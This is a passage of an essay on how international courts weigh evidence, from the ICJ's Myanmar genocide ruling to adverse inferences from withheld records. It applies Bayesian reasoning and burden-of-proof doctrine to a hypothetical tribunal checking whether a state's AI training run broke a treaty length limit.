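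The court last applied these standards in a major case on 19 November 2026, when it found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, during military operations in 2017. It had never before found a state responsible for committing genocide. In May, Opinio Juris' *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ* (2026) had argued that the court's tests were structurally designed to make such findings rare.

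Much of the dispute about proof concerned outside investigators. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the judges could rely on the Yugoslavia tribunal, which had already tried individuals and heard witnesses under cross-examination. The Gambia relied heavily on a UN fact-finding mission, which had required only "reasonable grounds to believe" its findings. Myanmar's lawyers argued that the mission had no mandate to produce court evidence and had not applied the court's standard of proof, according to a passage of argument annotated on Hypothesis (2026). Their lead counsel, Christopher Staker, also warned against assuming that a campaigning group's report proves whatever fact it is cited for, as Courthouse News reported. In January 2026, the judges heard in person from only three witnesses and an expert for The Gambia and one witness for Myanmar, according to *ICJ*, a page from the UN's Independent Investigative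 Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM).

In *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Marko Milanovic explains that the court still required fully conclusive evidence and confirmed that the certainty needed depends on the seriousness of the allegation. The court treated the fact-finding mission's lower standard of proof as a reason for some caution, but it considered the mission's methods rigorous and its reports, on the whole, even more credible than similar sources it had used in earlier cases. The IIMM had collected evidence with proof beyond reasonable doubt in mind, and the court gave its reports considerable weight. Milanovic thinks the court would require equally strong proof of war crimes and crimes against humanity, though Judge Charlesworth took a different view.

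The standard still affected the result. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an unofficial guide to the judgment, the court was "fully convinced" that Myanmar intended to destroy a substantial part of the group, but held that The Gambia had not conclusively proved one of the four kinds of genocidal act it alleged. The contents list of the International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) identifies this act as imposing measures to prevent births.

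Digital material mattered in the case partly because investigators had worked on it first. The IIMM draws on social media, photographs and videos, and IIMM (2026) lists open-source and geospatial analysis among its technical capabilities. In 2020 it received material from the Rohingya Genocide Archive, which now holds more than 600 videos. WITNESS, which helped build the archive, explains in *The truth cannot be erased* (2026) that the archivists downloaded each video with its metadata, hashed it and recorded where it came from. The judgment also has a passage on a military network on Facebook.

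A court may accept technical findings made to a lower standard if the method was careful, which is fairly encouraging for an inspectorate that checks training records. The inspectorate would still be wise to work to the higher standard from the first visit, because it cannot know which inspection will end up in court. It should also keep the underlying files, since an accused state will want to use them to challenge the report.

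Even good records may not settle a case. In *Gambia v. Myanmar* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), written on the day of the judgment, Milanovic explained that the six dissenting judges accused the majority of being substantially more flexible about evidence than the court had been before. The dissenters thought that the investigators' evidence, even if entirely true, did not make an intent to destroy the group the only reasonable inference, because forced displacement or collective punishment could explain the same acts.

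Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, points out that the judges agreed on the test but disagreed about what the evidence allowed. Klamberg wants courts to ask whether evidence supports each alternative explanation, and whether that explanation would exclude genocidal intent. The same two questions would be useful for R-12. If the operator says that its 40 jobs were 40 separate experiments but cannot produce a plan or result from any of them, the explanation has no support. If it instead proves that the cluster was answering users' questions on day 45, this still does not exclude training on the other half of the chips.

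R-12's judges would have an easier task in one respect, because a limit on the length of a run does not depend on anyone's intentions. They would only have to decide what the chips did. If the treaty banned training for a particular purpose, such as building a weapon, they would also have to consider intent.

### What one positive test is worth

Suppose an expert reports that a test has flagged R-12 as a prohibited run. The test catches 87 per cent of prohibited runs and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of permitted ones, the rates that the simulated building meter achieved against its hardest disguise over a full day. The flag does not make it 99.9 per cent certain that R-12 is prohibited, because the 0.1 per cent is the chance that a permitted run will be flagged, not the chance that a flagged run is permitted.

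In a million runs, of which one in 1,000 is prohibited, the test would flag 870 of the 1,000 prohibited runs and 999 of the 999,000 permitted ones. Only 870 of the 1,869 flagged runs, or about 47 per cent, would be prohibited. The test wrongly flags just 0.1 per cent of permitted runs, but there are so many of them that false alarms outnumber correct ones.

The same calculation is quicker with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false:

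$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{999}}_{\text{odds before the flag}} \times \underbrace{\frac{0.87}{0.001}}_{870} \approx 0.87$$

The middle number, 870, is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more often the test flags a prohibited run than a permitted one. Odds of 0.87 to 1 are a probability of about 47 per cent. The flag makes a prohibited run much more likely than before, but the probability is still just short of the balance of probabilities. Reaching 95 per cent from the same starting odds would require a likelihood ratio of about 19,000, and reaching 99 per cent would require nearly 99,000.

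| Share of runs that are prohibited | Chance that a flagged run is prohibited | Chance that an unflagged run is prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 0.13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 0.013% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 0.0013% |

Nobody would know which row applied, because the treaty does not exist and nobody knows how often states would cheat on it. How a run came to the tribunal's attention gives some guidance. If inspectors screened 10,000 runs and accused the operator of R-12 only because the test flagged it, the starting probability should be low, since the test would also have flagged about ten permitted runs. If a credible engineer had named R-12 before anyone tested it, the first row might be closer. The judges could not then count the engineer's statement again as confirmation of the flag.

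It would be reasonable for the expert to report how much more likely the result is if the run was prohibited than if it was permitted, and to leave the final probability to the judges, who have heard the other evidence. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes recommended this kind of reporting in 2015. An expert who says that R-12 is "99.9 per cent certain" to be prohibited has assumed something about how common cheating is, perhaps without noticing.

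The error rates are uncertain too. If a test raises no false alarms in $n$ independent trials on permitted runs, the true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as about $3/n$. An expert would need around 3,000 trials without a false alarm to support a claimed rate of 0.1 per cent. After 300, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. The likelihood ratio would then be 87, and a flag under the one-in-1,000 assumption would leave the probability at about 8 per cent. The trials also have to resemble the accused operator's work. The tribunal can learn little from a rate measured on ordinary chatbots if the operator's site runs large batches of model evaluations, which can produce a power pattern much like training.

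### When a second test helps

One remedy is to run a second test. If it has the same error rates as the first, and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, a second flag multiplies the odds by 870 again. The probability then rises from 47 per cent to 99.87 per cent, which most people would find convincing.

In practice, different tests often make the same mistakes. If a meter on the building's supply wrongly flags a permitted batch of evaluations, a second meter on the same cable probably will too. The important figure is how often the second test also flags the permitted runs that the first wrongly flagged. The table assumes that one run in 1,000 is prohibited and that the second test catches 87 per cent of the prohibited runs that the first one caught.

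| Share of the first test's false alarms that the second test repeats | Chance that a run flagged twice is prohibited |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 99.87% |
| 1% | 98.7% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 87% | 47% |

In the last row, the second test flags permitted and prohibited runs equally often once the first has flagged them, so it adds nothing.

In 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons after a paediatrician put the chance of two natural cot deaths in such a family at 1 in 73 million. The figure came from squaring the chance of one death, about 1 in 8,500, which assumes that the two deaths were independent. But brothers share genes and a home, so whatever caused one death could make another more likely. The Royal Statistical Society publicly objected to the calculation. Appeal judges freed Clark in 2003, after undisclosed medical test results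 came to light.

For R-12, a tribunal should prefer tests that would fail for different reasons. Meter readings can make evaluations look like training. An engineer who worked on the run is very unlikely to confuse the two, but might lie. A customs record of failed chips has other weaknesses. Three programs that analyse the same power recording are much less useful, however different their mathematics looks, because a contaminated recording would distort the results of all three.

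Judges should also be wary of assuming that two tests fail independently when a clever adversary is involved. An operator who expects both a power meter and a network tap may design a disguise that defeats both. The tests would then tend to miss the same violations, and two clean results would be much weaker evidence of compliance than their separate error rates suggest.

### The burden of proof when records are gone

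Normally the state that alleges a fact has to prove it, so the accuser would have to show that R-12 continued past day 30. The International Court of Justice softened this rule in 2010, in a case that Guinea brought over the Democratic Republic of the Congo's treatment of a businessman, Ahmadou Sadio Diallo. The court said that the burden may depend on the kind of fact at issue. It is hard to prove that officials failed to do something, such as tell a detainee why he was arrested, but the officials can usually produce a document showing that they did it. By the same reasoning, if an operator says it deleted its checkpoints under a routine schedule, a tribunal could fairly require it to produce the schedule.

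When a state refuses to produce a record, Article 49 of the court's Statute lets the judges do little more than note the refusal. In *Corfu Channel*, the judges wanted to see British naval orders to help them decide whether the warships had been on an innocent passage or a mission to intimidate Albania. Britain withheld the orders as secret, so the judges looked at how the ships had behaved and concluded that the passage was innocent.

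Bosnia did little better in 2007, when it wanted the full minutes of Serbia's Supreme Defence Council. The Yugoslavia tribunal had received them under a promise of confidentiality, and the public version had passages blacked out. The court declined to ask Serbia for the full minutes, partly because Bosnia already had so much other evidence. It said it had noted Bosnia's suggestion that the court could draw its own conclusions, but it did not announce any. Vice-President Al-Khasawneh dissented, arguing that the hidden passages could have shed light on Serbia's intent and responsibility. The precedent is discouraging for an accuser who needs a blacked-out part of a scheduler's database.

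The European Court of Human Rights has been readier to draw an adverse inference, which means treating a party's silence or missing evidence as a sign that the evidence would have hurt that party's case. The court's rules allow this when a state withholds information or does not take part effectively. Russia stopped taking part in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* after the Council of Europe expelled it in 2022. In its July 2025 judgment, the court still examined whether the evidence supported each claim, rather than treating Russia's absence as an admission. It required proof beyond reasonable doubt, though under its case law strong and consistent inferences can meet that standard. It found Russia responsible for many violations, including the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in July 2014, which killed 298 people. It did not need to decide whether Russian soldiers or separatists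 had fired the missile, because Russia was responsible for both. It also held that Russia had broken a separate duty to help the court establish the facts.

### Should a gap count against the operator?

The main argument for an adverse inference is that it discourages operators from destroying evidence. If missing records never counted against the state that lost them, a guilty operator would have reason to delete everything, and the states with the most to hide would be the hardest to hold responsible. The operator also knows what was in the files, so if the loss was innocent, it can usually offer other evidence.

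However, honest operators often delete checkpoints to save space, and a state may refuse to show its training settings for the same reason Britain gave for withholding the naval orders. If a tribunal treated every refusal as proof of guilt, an accuser could either obtain a rival's secrets or win the case, which could encourage weak accusations made for that purpose.

Likelihood ratios help to show when each side is right. Suppose 90 per cent of guilty operators would have a gap after day 30, but so would 60 per cent of innocent ones, because their software deletes old files. The gap multiplies the odds of guilt by only 1.5. Combined with the flag that left R-12 at 47 per cent, it would raise the probability of guilt to about 57 per cent. Now suppose a treaty requires operators to keep these files and only 2 per cent of innocent operators lose them. The same gap multiplies the odds by 45 and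 raises the probability to about 97 per cent. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the innocent causes of gaps are unrelated to the causes of false alarms. But the strength of the inference depends mostly on how rarely an innocent operator would have the gap.

A clear duty to preserve records, announced before the training run, helps the accuser more than a general rule about adverse inferences. Without such a duty, a tribunal should give a gap in the records little weight unless something else makes it suspicious, such as a deletion the night before an inspection. Secrecy also becomes a weaker excuse as the operator gets safer ways to cooperate. A state might reasonably refuse to give its settings to a rival's experts, but if it also refuses to let neutral experts test them in its own building, judges can fairly begin to suspect that it is hiding something.

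Some gaps in the records will remain unexplained, but a tribunal can still punish the destruction of records without guessing what they contained. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, the court ordered Myanmar in 2020 to preserve evidence. According to WITNESS, the court later found that Myanmar had broken this order by burning and bulldozing the sites of its crimes, and that the destruction had materially obstructed investigation. The case took seven years from filing to judgment. In a dispute over R-12, an accuser should ask for a preservation order on the first day, before the operator's software deletes another week of files.
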